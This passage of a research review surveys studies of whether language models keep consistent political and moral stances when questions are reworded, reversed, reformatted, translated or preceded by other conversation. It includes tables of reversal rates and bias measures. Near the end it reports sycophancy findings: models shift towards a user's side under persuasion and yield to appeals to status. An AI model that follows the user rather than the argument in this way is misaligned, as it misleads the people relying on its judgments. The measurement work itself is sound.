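Model size explains much of the difference between the results of the Political Compass study and ValueConsistency. The Political Compass study ran its paraphrase test on a 7-billion-parameter model and GPT-3.5, while ValueConsistency left out most small models. But Moore et al. and Khan et al. both tested GPT-4o, so size cannot explain why their results disagree.

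The answer scale probably matters more there. Most ValueConsistency questions have two answers, so a model has to give the opposite answer before it looks seriously inconsistent. On a four-point scale, moving from "rather important" to "very important" also counts as a change. Moore and colleagues mainly reworded the question, whereas Khan and colleagues kept its wording and changed the instructions and options around it. A model can be robust to one kind of change and sensitive to the other.

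The studies also set different standards for consistency. Röttger and colleagues counted any contradiction among ten wordings. Khan and colleagues looked for statistically significant shifts, which can be small, and Moore and colleagues asked whether models did worse than people. All three sets of measurements could be correct for one model that usually stays on the same side of a question, switches sides on a minority of disputed questions, and changes how strongly it answers when the format changes.

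Results also depend on whether a study reports individual answers or an overall score. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) had models vote on parliamentary motions under several phrasings. Smaller models sometimes switched their vote, but their overall political leanings stayed the same. GPT-3.5 was highly stable in this test, though it had contradicted itself on more than a third of the Political Compass propositions. Its votes may have been more stable because a motion proposes something specific, whereas a proposition such as "all authority should be questioned" is open to interpretation.

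### Realistic writing requests

People ask chatbots to write something more often than they give them political questionnaires. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) combined 3,916 request templates from real conversations, such as "write a blog about", with 212 political issues. They ran 1,000 of the templates on eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, and sampled five replies to each prompt at temperature 1. Llama 3.1 70B then classified all eight models' texts, including its own, as only positive, mostly positive, neutral, mostly negative, only negative, or a refusal.

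Every model had a majority stance on more than 70% of the issues, meaning that at least half of its texts on the issue fell into one category. GPT-4o-mini had one on 180 of the 212 issues. It was usually neutral on 69 of those and usually took a side on the other 111. The requests ranged from academic papers to raps, so this is good evidence that a model's leaning can persist through large changes in the task.

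A majority stance still allows a lot of variation. If half the texts on an issue were neutral and the rest were split evenly among the other categories, two randomly chosen texts would match only 30% of the time. Some mismatches would be minor, such as "mostly positive" against "only positive".

Consistency also differed greatly between issues. On legalising same-sex marriage, supportive texts led opposed ones by 91 to 95 percentage points, depending on the model, so at least nine in ten texts were supportive. On the death penalty, opposed texts led by only about 50 points, so between half and three quarters of the texts opposed it and up to a quarter may have supported it.

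Röttger and colleagues pooled all the replies for each issue, so their results do not show how much of the variation came from chance and how much from the request. They could have separated the two, because they sampled every prompt five times.

### Tests on newer models

*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 24 issues, many of them international disputes, using three wordings of each question. The table counts the issues on which at least one wording produced the opposite stance.

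| Model | Issues with a reversed stance, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3 |
| o3-mini | 3 |
| Grok-3-mini | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 11 |

The Mistral model is the same version that contradicted itself on 14 propositions in the Political Compass study. Its place at the bottom of this list suggests that later and larger models are more stable than the early results imply. The newest model in any of these rewording studies is GPT-5, from August 2025, so the studies don't show how the leading models of 2026 would do.

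Alali and colleagues sampled each wording only once and report using a temperature of 0.9, although GPT-5 may not accept that setting. Some reversals could therefore be chance, and a single answer per wording could miss instability. A difference of one reversal versus three between models means little, but a gap as large as one versus eleven is hard to attribute to chance. The reversals were concentrated on certain issues, with eight of the nine models reversing themselves on Kashmir and none doing so on seven other issues.

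Language had a larger effect in Alali and colleagues' study than in ValueConsistency. When a dispute involved countries with different languages, the models tended to favour the side whose language the prompt used. Alali and colleagues attribute this to the training data. Turkish and Greek writers probably take opposite sides in the dispute over the Aegean islands, and there is less reason to expect such a split on the American domestic questions that Moore and colleagues translated.

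Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, returned to the Political Compass Test with eight open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model the test in 300 configurations that varied the language (14 in all), the instructions, the answer labels and the order of the options. For each coordinate C and configuration s, they split the total variance into two parts:

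Var(C) = E[Var(C | s)] + Var(E[C | s])

The first part is within-prompt variation and the second is between-prompt variation. Language was one of the strongest influences, often moving a coordinate by 0.5 to 0.8 points. These shifts are much smaller than the three-point movements in the 2024 study, but the figures are not directly comparable because the three-point movements were the largest, not typical ones.

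In the four largest models, changing the temperature left the total variation roughly the same, but at low temperatures the models varied less within a prompt and more between prompts, as in the earlier example of three phrasings.

Larger models also leaned more consistently in one direction. In the smallest Gemma model, 50% of the economic answers pointed left, compared with 71% in the largest. A score around 50% could come from random answering or from firm but mixed views. But the smallest model stayed at 50% even when the prompt gave it a left-wing or right-wing role, so it was probably ignoring the content of the questions. Its position near the centre of the compass is therefore not evidence of moderate views.

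Debevc and colleagues also had the models write a free-text answer before choosing the option closest to it, and this systematically shifted the coordinates. Only 12 pairs of prompts per model matched closely enough to compare directly, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

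## Reversing or recasting the question

When a tester reverses a question instead of rewording it, a model has to change its answer to keep its position. Many models fail this test, often because of the answer format rather than a change in position.

### A bias towards "no"

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared language models with people in four studies. They asked GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 either to advise someone facing a dilemma or to answer as a participant would.

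The first study used 22 dilemmas and a representative American sample of 285 people. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that 13 were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow assisted suicide, and nine set self-interest against the good of a group. In the moral dilemmas, the models favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did, a tendency psychologists call *omission bias*. This need not be inconsistent, since someone can believe that causing a harm is worse than failing to prevent one.

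In the second study, with 474 people, Cheung and colleagues reworded the questions to swap which action "yes" and "no" referred to, without changing the actions themselves. Most of the models leaned towards "no" under both wordings, a bias that is harder to defend. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, names GPT-4o as the exception.

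404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates the problem with a person on an important call whose roommate needs help. In one version, the question is whether to leave the call and help. In the other, it is whether to stay on the call. A model that answers "no" to both advises staying in the first case and leaving in the second.

The third study used everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. According to 404 Media, reversing the question moved the 491 human participants' answers by 4.6 percentage points on average and the models' answers by between 9.8 and 33.7 points, so even the least affected model was about twice as sensitive as people. Moore and colleagues had found large models at least as consistent as people when they reworded questions, so a model can match people on rewording and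 do much worse on reversal. The Reddit study also compares people and models more fairly than theirs did, because it uses average answers for both.

The last study looked for the cause by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version showed both biases. The version without fine-tuning showed neither, and neither did Centaur, which was fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. This suggests that the cause is the training that turns a model into a chatbot rather than fine-tuning in general, but the evidence comes from only one family of models.

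### What a single "yes" contains

Other formatting details can matter too. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgments were highly sensitive to relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about those judgments could not be upheld.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, identified which parts of the question format affect the answer. The experiment gave ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google 20 established dilemmas, nearly all with the same text that Cheung and colleagues had used. Most models ran at several reasoning settings, for a total of 23 configurations and 1.35 million calls. Each call was a fresh conversation at temperature 1. The main results use 18 of the dilemmas because some models refused to answer two about a vet.

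In each dilemma, one course of action does harm or breaks a rule for the greater good, and the other follows the rule. Suppose a prompt asks whether the model approves of the greater-good course, offers "yes or no", and gets the answer "yes". The model may approve of that course, or it may tend to write "yes" whatever the question, or to choose the option printed first. We can't tell which of these explains the "yes" from that answer alone.

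Huang separates them by changing one at a time, starting with the verb. Let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses the greater-good course when "yes" is the endorsing answer, as in "Do you approve?". Let p₋ be the probability that it endorses the same course when "no" is the endorsing answer, as in "Do you oppose?". Then:

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

Here z is the model's stance, from −1 (always favors the rule) to +1 (always favors the greater good), and b is the bias from the answer form. If the form raises one probability and lowers the other by the same amount, these effects cancel in the sum. The stance cancels in the difference, leaving only the effect of the form.

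For example, a model might say "yes" to "Do you approve?" 90% of the time and "no" to "Do you oppose?" 20% of the time. Both answers endorse the course of action, so the model's stance is 0.9 + 0.2 − 1 = 0.1 and its form bias is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. It is close to neutral but usually says "yes" to both questions, so a tester who asked only the "approve" question would report strong approval.

The next step is to reverse the printed order, so that half the prompts offer "no or yes". A pull towards the first option then favours "yes" in one order and "no" in the other, whereas a pull towards the word "yes" stays the same. Half the difference between the two biases is therefore the effect of position, and half their sum is the effect of the word:

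b(position) = ½ [b(yes first) − b(no first)]

b(word) = ½ [b(yes first) + b(no first)]

The word "yes" still carries the affirmative verdict, so Huang also replaces the words with neutral labels, such as "A" for yes and "B" for no. Huang then varies the verb, the meaning of each letter and the printed order independently, which gives eight versions of each question. Comparing the versions separates four influences on the answer: the model's stance, a preference for one letter, a preference for one position, and *verdict attachment*, which is a preference for giving the affirmative verdict whatever the question asks.

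### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna

All 23 configurations showed at least one statistically significant bias. Huang tested many components without correcting for the number of tests, so a single small effect in one configuration is weak evidence. The largest effects are well beyond chance, and they differed in type between models.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off had the largest bias in the ordinary yes/no format, at −0.91. A bias of −1 would mean saying "no" every time, so Sonnet must have said "no" to about 95% of the questions, counting "approve" and "oppose" together. The word "no" contributed −0.70 and its position as the second option −0.21. With "no" printed first, the bias would have been −0.49, or "no" to about three questions in four.

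When Sonnet 4.5 answered with letters, its verdict attachment was +0.04, consistent with zero. It favoured the word "no" and the option printed last, but had no general tendency to reject what a question proposed. The −0.91 figure comes from fewer complete sets of answers than Huang had planned, though the missing sets are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

With reasoning off, GPT-5.6 Luna showed almost no bias in the yes/no format (−0.08 overall and −0.03 from the word, both consistent with zero). But when it answered with letters, its verdict attachment was +0.42, the largest in the study. The attachment persisted across five sets of labels and three reasoning settings, ranging from +0.16 to +0.42.

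Huang concludes that a test using only reversed and reordered yes/no questions would rate Luna among the best models and miss its largest bias. That bias is a good reason to distrust Luna's answers in letters, but it doesn't show that Luna's yes/no answers are misleading. A preference for the affirmative verdict should also make a model say "yes" to both "approve" and "oppose", but Luna didn't tend to do this. Perhaps a bias towards the word "no" cancels the preference, or the preference appears only when the model must convert a verdict into a letter.

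The attachment also depends on how the tester reverses the question. Huang's main test reverses it by changing a single verb. When Huang swapped the whole question instead, as Cheung and colleagues had done, Luna's attachment fell to between +0.07 and +0.13, and none of these values was clearly different from zero.

### Close dilemmas and settled ones

Like rounding errors, form bias changes an answer most easily when the model is nearly undecided. Huang describes this with the same S-shaped function that turns a model's scores into probabilities:

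p₊ = σ((θ + m)/s) and p₋ = σ((θ − m)/s), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

Here θ is the model's stance on a dilemma, measured separately, and m is how far the answer form shifts that stance. The quantity s sets how gradually the model's answers change as its stance moves from one side to the other. The table gives the results for a model with m and s both equal to 0.2.

| Stance θ | Endorsement when "yes" endorses | Endorsement when "no" endorses | Form bias b (calculated) |
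|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tied) | 73% | 27% | 0.46 |
| 0.4 | 95% | 73% | 0.22 |
| 0.8 (settled) | 99% | 95% | 0.04 |

The model is equally susceptible in all three rows, but a test made up of settled questions would hardly detect this susceptibility. For example, only three dilemmas were close for Gemini 3 Flash, and its small average bias combined two large pulls in opposite directions. GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning off also had a small average bias, but 17 of the 18 dilemmas were close for it, so it is probably robust to the answer format.

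### Recovering the stance

The sceptical studies of survey questions found that the answer format could change what a model appeared to believe. Huang's results partly support them, because a single yes/no answer from Sonnet 4.5 reveals almost nothing about its position. But if the format causes the distortion, a tester can measure the position in several other ways and check whether the results agree.

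One of Huang's alternatives was to ask 24 rating questions per dilemma, varying the scale, the direction of its endpoints, the wording and which of the two courses the model rated. The stance θ, which ranges from −1 to +1, is the average acceptability of the greater-good course minus that of the other course. Estimates of θ typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 across equivalent rating questions, far less than the yes/no bias of the worst models.

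Another alternative was free text, in which the model had to write in its own words what it would do and separate judge models classified the reply. Of 23,035 replies, 97.5% took a side that judges from two model families both identified. The judges agreed on 99.3% of the replies they both scored and never assigned one reply to opposite sides. In the Political Compass study, most models had avoided picking an answer, but Huang used newer models and prompts that told them they must decide.

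The free-text stances matched the ratings well, with a median correlation of 0.87 across 21 configurations. They matched the stance z from the balanced forced choices equally well. The sceptics are therefore right about single answers, but a tester who combines several formats can often recover a stable stance.

The recovered stance has limits. A correlation of 0.87 leaves about a quarter of the variance unexplained, and two methods that rank the dilemmas similarly may still disagree on individual ones. Huang also never changed the story texts, so these results cannot explain why the models Lee tested often reversed their choice when a new story presented the same conflict. The dilemmas are well known and may have been in the models' training data. The recovered stance is also an average over many forms of a question, and a user who asks Sonnet 4.5 a single yes/no question would probably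 still get a "no".

### "Should" and "should not"

In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) reversed a proposal instead of a question. In one of their 14 dilemmas, a struggling repairman cannot afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he could easily rob a store. The models had to agree or disagree with a proposal, either that he should rob the store or that he should not. In two longer versions, the proposal also mentioned the goal. It was either that he should save his daughter even if it means robbing the store, or that he should not save her if it means robbing the store.

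Sixteen models answered each version 30 times at temperature 0.7. Elkins and Chun counted an answer as endorsing the action if it agreed with "should" or disagreed with "should not".

| Proposal | Small open models | US commercial models | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should do it | 24% | 25% | 37% |
| Should not do it | 77% | 34% | 21% |
| Should pursue the goal even if it means doing it | 31% | 32% | 39% |
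| Should not pursue the goal if it means doing it | 100% | 57% | 44% |

The small models disagreed with the "should" wording 76% of the time and the "should not" wording 77% of the time, so they only appear to have changed from opposing the actions to supporting them. In Huang's terms this is a form bias of about −0.5, a strong tendency to answer "disagree". Elkins and Chun call these models the most *acquiescent*, even though that word normally means inclined to agree.

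Elkins and Chun had two people read 198 of the responses and judge the position taken in each. Of the 102 responses that the scoring rule counted as endorsements, only 63 supported the action. Another 25 opposed it, typically because the model had marked "disagree" and then argued against the action. Among the small models, the reasoning contradicted the decision in this way in 32% of responses, compared with 3% to 5% for the other groups.

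The effect of negation looks much smaller in these readings. After weighting for how the sample was drawn, support for the action is 34% under "should" and 26% under "should not". Under the scoring rule, averaged over all 16 models, it is 28% and 42%, a larger change in the opposite direction. The sample is too small to give exact rates, but it suggests that much of the apparent reversal comes from models misusing the answer labels.

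A person could also reject both proposals without contradiction if they think an action is allowed but not required. Elkins and Chun dismiss this possibility because the readers found only one response that took this view. However, the models had to choose "agree" or "disagree" before giving their reasons, which probably made the view less likely to appear in their responses.

Averaging over dilemmas can exaggerate instability, but it can also hide it, because shifts in opposite directions cancel. The US models' overall endorsement looks nearly consistent, rising only from 25% to 34%. But on the robbery dilemma it rose from 40% to 98%, and in the medical dilemmas the commercial models' endorsement fell from 41% to 7%.

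*Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun, 2026), a companion paper, reports on 23 models with the same four framings, seven subject areas and 30 samples per framing. Both papers score a model by the gap between its highest and lowest endorsement rates across the four framings. The larger paper includes all 16 models from the smaller one, and many of the scores nearly match. Averaged over subject areas, the larger paper's scores are 0.86 for Phi-4-mini and 0.34 for GPT-5 mini, and the smaller paper reports 0.86 and 0.33. Qwen3-8B is an exception, with 0.78 in the larger paper and 0.34 in the smaller.

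The two papers therefore probably share most of their data, although they describe the prompt differently, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other. The larger paper reports 39,975 valid decisions, slightly more than the 38,640 its design allows for 23 models, so its exact counts call for some caution.

### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning usually reduced the largest biases without removing them all. In Huang's experiment, it moved the yes/no bias closer to zero by 0.70 for Sonnet 4.5 and by 0.28 for Claude Opus 5. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning almost eliminated the bias towards the last option, but the bias from the answer word remained. GPT-5.4 mini became more biased, from +0.01 with no reasoning to +0.19 at low effort and +0.11 at high effort.

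Models do not always reason when asked to. At the low-effort setting, Claude Sonnet 5 produced no reasoning on 99% of calls and GPT-5.6 Luna produced none on 61%. A comparison between "reasoning on" and "reasoning off" may therefore be between two sets of immediate answers.

The effect of reasoning is also mixed in the negation studies. Elkins and Chun found that Grok 4.1's average gap between framings was 0.20 with reasoning and 0.47 without it. But in their larger paper, which gives results by subject, the gap rose with reasoning from 0 to 0.57 on the war dilemmas and fell from 0.50 to 0.02 on the science ones. Kimi K2's thinking version was slightly more stable overall than its standard version, but its gap on the legal dilemmas was 0.40, compared with 0.05 for the standard version. Each subject has only two dilemmas, so one unstable dilemma can produce a large change. Reasoning helps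 in many cases, but a tester cannot assume that it will help on a particular question.

### Equivalent framings and framings that add a reason

A changed answer is evidence of inconsistency only if the two framings present the same decision with the same information. Some pairs of framings meet this standard better than others.

| Pair of framings | Could a consistent respondent change position? |
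|---|---|
| "Yes or no" and "no or yes" | No |
| "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" | No, though someone neutral might say "no" to both |
| "He should" and "he should not" | No, though someone who thinks the act optional might reject both |
| "80% chance of success" and "20% chance of not succeeding" | No, unless the choice of words hints at something more |
| "A post with harmful ideology" and "a contested idea raising an open debate" | Yes, because the descriptions supply different reasons |

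*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested probability framings with 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal rights, in which somebody considers a risky action such as an investment. Each scenario gave the chance of success as 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%, or the matching chance of failure. Seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were run at temperature zero and answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" on whether the person should act.

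The recommendation changed in 32.4% of 6,644 comparisons, but it switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.6% of comparisons. The most common change was from "uncertain" when the prompt mentioned success to "no" when it mentioned failure, followed by "yes" to "uncertain". Together these made up 92% of the changes, and both made the advice more cautious. If the models had been limited to "yes" and "no", each "uncertain" would have become one or the other, so the same leanings could have produced very few reversals or a great many.

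GPT-4o-mini changed its recommendation 63% of the time, while the other six models did so 22% to 33% of the time. The models also rated the action as riskier when the prompt mentioned failure. On a five-point scale, the average increase was 0.54 when the chance of success was 20% and 0.11 when it was 80%.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether the disagreement between the two framings was random variation by running three models three times on 32 scenarios, reworded to sound more conversational. Recommendations still differed much more often between framings than between repeats of the same framing. Restating the probabilities in a standard form cut the rate of changed recommendations from 34.2% to 6.7%, so the way the prompt expressed the probability caused most of the changes. A user who mentions the chance of failure may be hinting at a worry that an adviser could reasonably address, but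 the hint is a poor reason to change the recommendation, because the odds are the same.

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, tested framings that change more of the content. Their benchmark covers moral dilemmas, medical triage, Supreme Court cases and conflicts between personal obligations. They rewrote each case in three ways:

- Value framing told the story in terms that favour a particular value, such as care for others or freedom of expression.
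- Time framing presented one option through its short-term consequences and the other through its long-term ones.
- Vivid framing described an option in more concrete and dramatic language.

Hwang and colleagues had three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters make each decision several times, and took the majority answer. The average flip rate was 28.6%. They also measured how often the models changed their decision after an ordinary paraphrase, and subtracting that baseline changes the results. The table shows averages across the three models.

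| Framing | Flip rate | Flip rate after a paraphrase | Excess, in percentage points (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 41.1% | 20.3% | 20.8 |
| Time | 30.4% | 19.7% | 10.7 |
| Vivid | 13.3% | 14.6% | −1.3 |

Vivid language caused no more flips than an ordinary paraphrase, but value framing caused about twice as many. With Llama 3.1 8B, about three quarters of the value-framing flips involved a large change in the model's probabilities, compared with about a fifth of the paraphrase flips, so most of the paraphrase flips happened where the model was nearly tied between answers.

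Hwang and colleagues describe all three framings as preserving the facts, but the value and time framings can add a reason to decide differently. A moderator's task, for example, is often to decide whether a post is "harmful" or merely "contested". Time framing had its largest effect in medical triage, where Llama's flip rate was 79%, compared with 12% in the moral dilemmas. A doctor deciding which patient to treat should consider whether the consequences for one of them are immediate.

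The design also made reversals more likely, because Hwang and colleagues identified the option a model preferred and then wrote the framing to favour the other one. The paraphrases favoured neither option. The excess therefore measures how often a one-sided description can reverse a model's decision. Descriptions of the same case by two neutral people would probably cause fewer reversals. The excess is also weaker evidence of inconsistency than the gain-loss result, because a model with settled values could reasonably respond to some of the content in the new descriptions.

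## Changing the conversation before the question

Earlier text in the context can change a model's answer to the same question. The model processes that text through *attention*, which combines information from all the earlier words and gives more weight to those that look relevant. An irrelevant passage usually gets little weight but rarely none, so a conversation about chess can still slightly change an answer about euthanasia.

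Most tests of values miss this because they ask each question in a fresh context. In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) object that such tests ask many questions from one minimal context, while a deployed model meets many unforeseen contexts. They propose asking the same questions in many contexts. Tests that use a fresh context also capture only the model's first reply. In *Model vs. User* (2026), models tended to express a value strongly in their first reply and more mildly later, even when nobody had steered them.

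If earlier conversation changes a model's answer, the change is inconsistent only if that conversation gave no good reason for it. An argument about the question may be a good reason, but discussion of an unrelated subject is not. The model's own earlier answers are sometimes a good reason. If it has said that most lawyers are honest, it should probably also say that most are trustworthy, but whether it has called chess dangerous should not affect whether it calls chess an art form.

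### An unrelated subject

Kovač and colleagues tested 21 models, the newest from January 2024. A second copy of each model played a human user and opened with a fixed message about grammar, jokes, poetry, history or chess. After three more messages, the user's next message was an item from a 40-item psychological questionnaire that scores the ten Schwartz values. The researchers asked each item separately after the same conversation, so the answers could not influence one another. The model played one of 60 characters from Tolkien's fiction or one of 50 real people in some runs, and had no role in others.

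They borrowed two measures from psychology. *Rank-order stability* measures whether individuals keep their order relative to each other, such as whether Gandalf scores higher on benevolence than another character both after a chat about jokes and after a chat about chess. *Ipsative stability* measures whether one individual's values keep their order, such as whether Gandalf still puts benevolence above tradition when the topic changes. Both are correlations between pairs of topics, averaged over all pairs.

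A model can have high ipsative stability but low rank-order stability. If it gives every character nearly the same values, the order of values within each character will hold steady, but small chance differences will determine how the characters rank against one another. Mixtral 8x7B, the most stable model in the study, behaved much like this. As conversations grew from 3 messages to 43, its rank-order stability fell from 0.42 to 0.15, while its ipsative stability hardly changed. Kovač and colleagues found that its characters were drifting towards the same value profile.

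The ipsative results without a role are more informative about a model's own stated values. Mixtral scored 0.84, Qwen-72B 0.73 and the chat version of Llama 2 70B only 0.47. An unrelated chat left the ordering of values mostly intact in the best models of the time and rearranged it considerably in others. Chance accounts for some of the shortfall from 1, because the models sampled both the conversations and the answers. The correlations do not separate this chance variation from the effect of the topic.

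These results are for older models. The *Stick To Your Role! Leaderboard*, from Kovač's research group, the Flowers Team, repeats the role-playing test on newer open models. The last column of this table gives the probability that two individuals keep their order, which is ½ + arcsin(r)/π for a correlation of r if scores follow a bell curve.

| Who was tested | Rank-order stability | Chance that a pair keeps its order (calculated) |
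|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B as fictional characters, 2024 study | 0.43 | 64% |
| Mixtral 8x7B as real people, 2024 study | 0.50 | 67% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, leaderboard | 0.28 | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, leaderboard | 0.81 | 80% |
| People tested at 20 and again at 28 | 0.66 | 73% |

The human figure is only a rough guide, since those people had eight years to change and the models had a few messages. The Flowers Team also gave each character a different topic and added longer contexts, some built from Reddit posts. Mixtral's lower score suggests that this version of the test is harder, so the improvement in newer models is probably real. The improvement is uneven, though. Phi-4 scored 0.10, close to the zero expected from random answers, and Qwen3-8B (0.72) did slightly better than the much larger Qwen3-235B (0.68). The leaderboard has no ipsative scores, so it does not show how much more stable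 the models' own values have become.

Low drift can also hide an earlier failure. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), only 1.9% of GPT-4o's simulated people changed their value position over repeated conversations, by the stricter of two criteria. But the baseline was each person's first two conversations, so a simulated person who had already lost their assigned values by then counted as stable. Across the study's models, many simulated people assigned moderate values ended up with more traditional ones.

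Grammar and chess are also mild subjects. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that conversations about therapy and philosophy moved models' internal activity furthest from the pattern of their default assistant character. This finding is about internal activity, so it is only weak evidence that stated values would move too.

A short passage can have a large effect on a small model. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put moral questions after brief stories about things like a pleasant picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell. They removed any story that might excuse someone from a duty, such as a death in the family. In scenarios with a clearly right option, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run, the unpleasant stories lowered Llama 3.2 3B's probability of choosing that option by more than 30 percentage points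 on average.

The mood of the story explains only part of that drop. Compared with neutral stories, unpleasant ones lowered the probability by at most slightly more than 10 points in any model, and for Llama even the pleasant stories lowered it. Most of Llama's change therefore came from having extra text before the question. Three of the four models had only 3 to 4 billion parameters. The fourth, GPT-4.1, showed no significant change when it judged other people's behaviour, although unpleasant stories made it slightly less likely to make the right choice in the clear-cut scenarios.

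### An argument about the question

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for a position, had them discuss or read something, and then asked again. Each discussion paired models from different families for ten rounds. In debates, each model argued for a side, while in persuasion runs, one model tried to change the other's mind using an assigned technique. The questions were 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety concerns.

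In the reading test, the models read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, half of them conservative and half progressive, and answered 51 political survey questions. In a related test, they researched the same topics on the web. The table shows how often their stated positions changed.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Web research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
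| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0% | 9.5% |

The discussion and reading columns use different questions, so the gap between them does not measure how much more discussion shifts answers than reading does. Geng and colleagues also chose discussion questions on which models tend to disagree, and safety requests that one model accepted and another refused. Questions on which models agree would probably have produced smaller shifts.

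The percentages also include changes that would have happened anyway. A model with no leaning either way would change its answer to half the questions if asked them twice. GPT-5's 72.7% is well above that, but chance could account for part of the smaller figures, and Geng and colleagues do not subtract it. Their 0–100 agreement scale has a similar weakness. After a debate, GPT-5's ratings moved an average of 29 points away from its starting side, but noisy ratings tend to move towards the middle when repeated, and this measure counts that as a shift.

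Some of the change looks like a response to reasons. Geng and colleagues note that because Claude often refused the safety requests, it was more likely to convince the other model that a request might be harmful. A model should reconsider a request after a plausible warning about it.

The comparison of persuasion techniques is less reassuring. GPT-5 changed its position in 72.7% of cases when the other model offered facts, and in 64.4% when it cited the support of high-status people. DeepSeek changed slightly more often for high-status support (42.2%) than for facts (37.8%). Claude was more selective, changing in 27.2% of cases for facts and 15.1% for high-status support. This is not a clean test, because expert support can be a good reason to change position and the persuading models may have used other arguments too. But if a model changes its position about as often whatever kind of case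 someone makes, the quality of the reasons probably isn't causing the change. Most of the change in stated positions came in the early rounds.

In the reading test, the models shifted towards the politics of the texts they read. With conservative texts, the shift generally grew as the reading increased from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens. Progressive texts either shifted the models early or had little effect, perhaps because the models already leaned progressive and had less room to move in that direction.

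Geng and colleagues then hid the sentences closest in meaning to each survey question. On a small set of conservative texts, Grok 4 changed its position about 90% of the time when nothing was hidden and 83% to 90% of the time with up to 200 sentences hidden. They conclude that the text's general framing matters more than its information about the question. But an 80,000-word book has perhaps 4,000 sentences, so nearly all of the author's outlook remained. The result also rests on only about 30 combinations of text and question. If the conclusion holds, these shifts are closer to inconsistency than to learning, because a book's general tone is a poor reason to change a position on a specific issue such as gun control.

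When a user argues with a model, the model often goes from neutral to taking a side, rather than switching sides. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) reports that in a sample of 300 five-turn conversations, the model's verdict was the same at the start and end only 31.5% of the time. In 26.6% of conversations, the model went from staying neutral or refusing to answer to agreeing with the claim. The most common change from one turn to the next was from neutral to agreement, followed by neutral to disagreement. Models mostly moved towards the user's side. Taking a side after hearing an argument is reasonable, but if the model would have taken the opposite side with a different user, it is following the user more than the argument. To tell which it is following, a tester would have to give the same model equally good arguments for each side, and some bad ones.

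### The model's own earlier answers

Surveys often put several questions in one conversation, so each answer becomes part of the context for the next. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) isolated this effect in 22 open models with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters. The test used six yes/no questions about each of 120 subjects, such as chess, tomatoes and lawyers. Armstrong inserted "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer to one question, then measured how that word changed its answer to another.

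The measure uses log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no":

κ = log-odds of "yes" after an inserted "Yes" − log-odds of "yes" after an inserted "No"

A positive κ means that the first answer makes the same word more likely as the second answer. κ was positive for most pairs of questions in all three base models, but in only 4 of the 19 instruction-tuned models. In the other 15, an earlier "yes" made "no" more likely for more than half of the pairs.

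Answering the second question with the opposite word can still be consistent with the first answer. For example, someone who says that chess is a sport has some reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby. Armstrong did not score whether each pull made the two answers more consistent, so the share of positive pulls does not show whether models were agreeing with themselves.

One result does point to inconsistency. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 was pulled towards the same word in 12% of pairs when the system prompt described it as a survey respondent, and in 81% when the prompt described it as a helpful assistant. The questions had the same logical relations under both prompts, so for many pairs the pull must have worked against consistency under one of them. The other five models Armstrong compared this way changed much less.

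Armstrong also compared the models' internal activity after an inserted "Yes" with their activity after an inserted "No". Much of the difference was common to all the topics. Removing that common part from a range of layers left at most 17% of the effect, whereas removing a random component usually left nearly all of it. An earlier answer therefore seems to leave a general trace of "yes" or "no", and the next question determines which way that trace shifts the next answer. This looks more like the form biases that Huang measured than like reasoning about what the earlier answer commits the model to.

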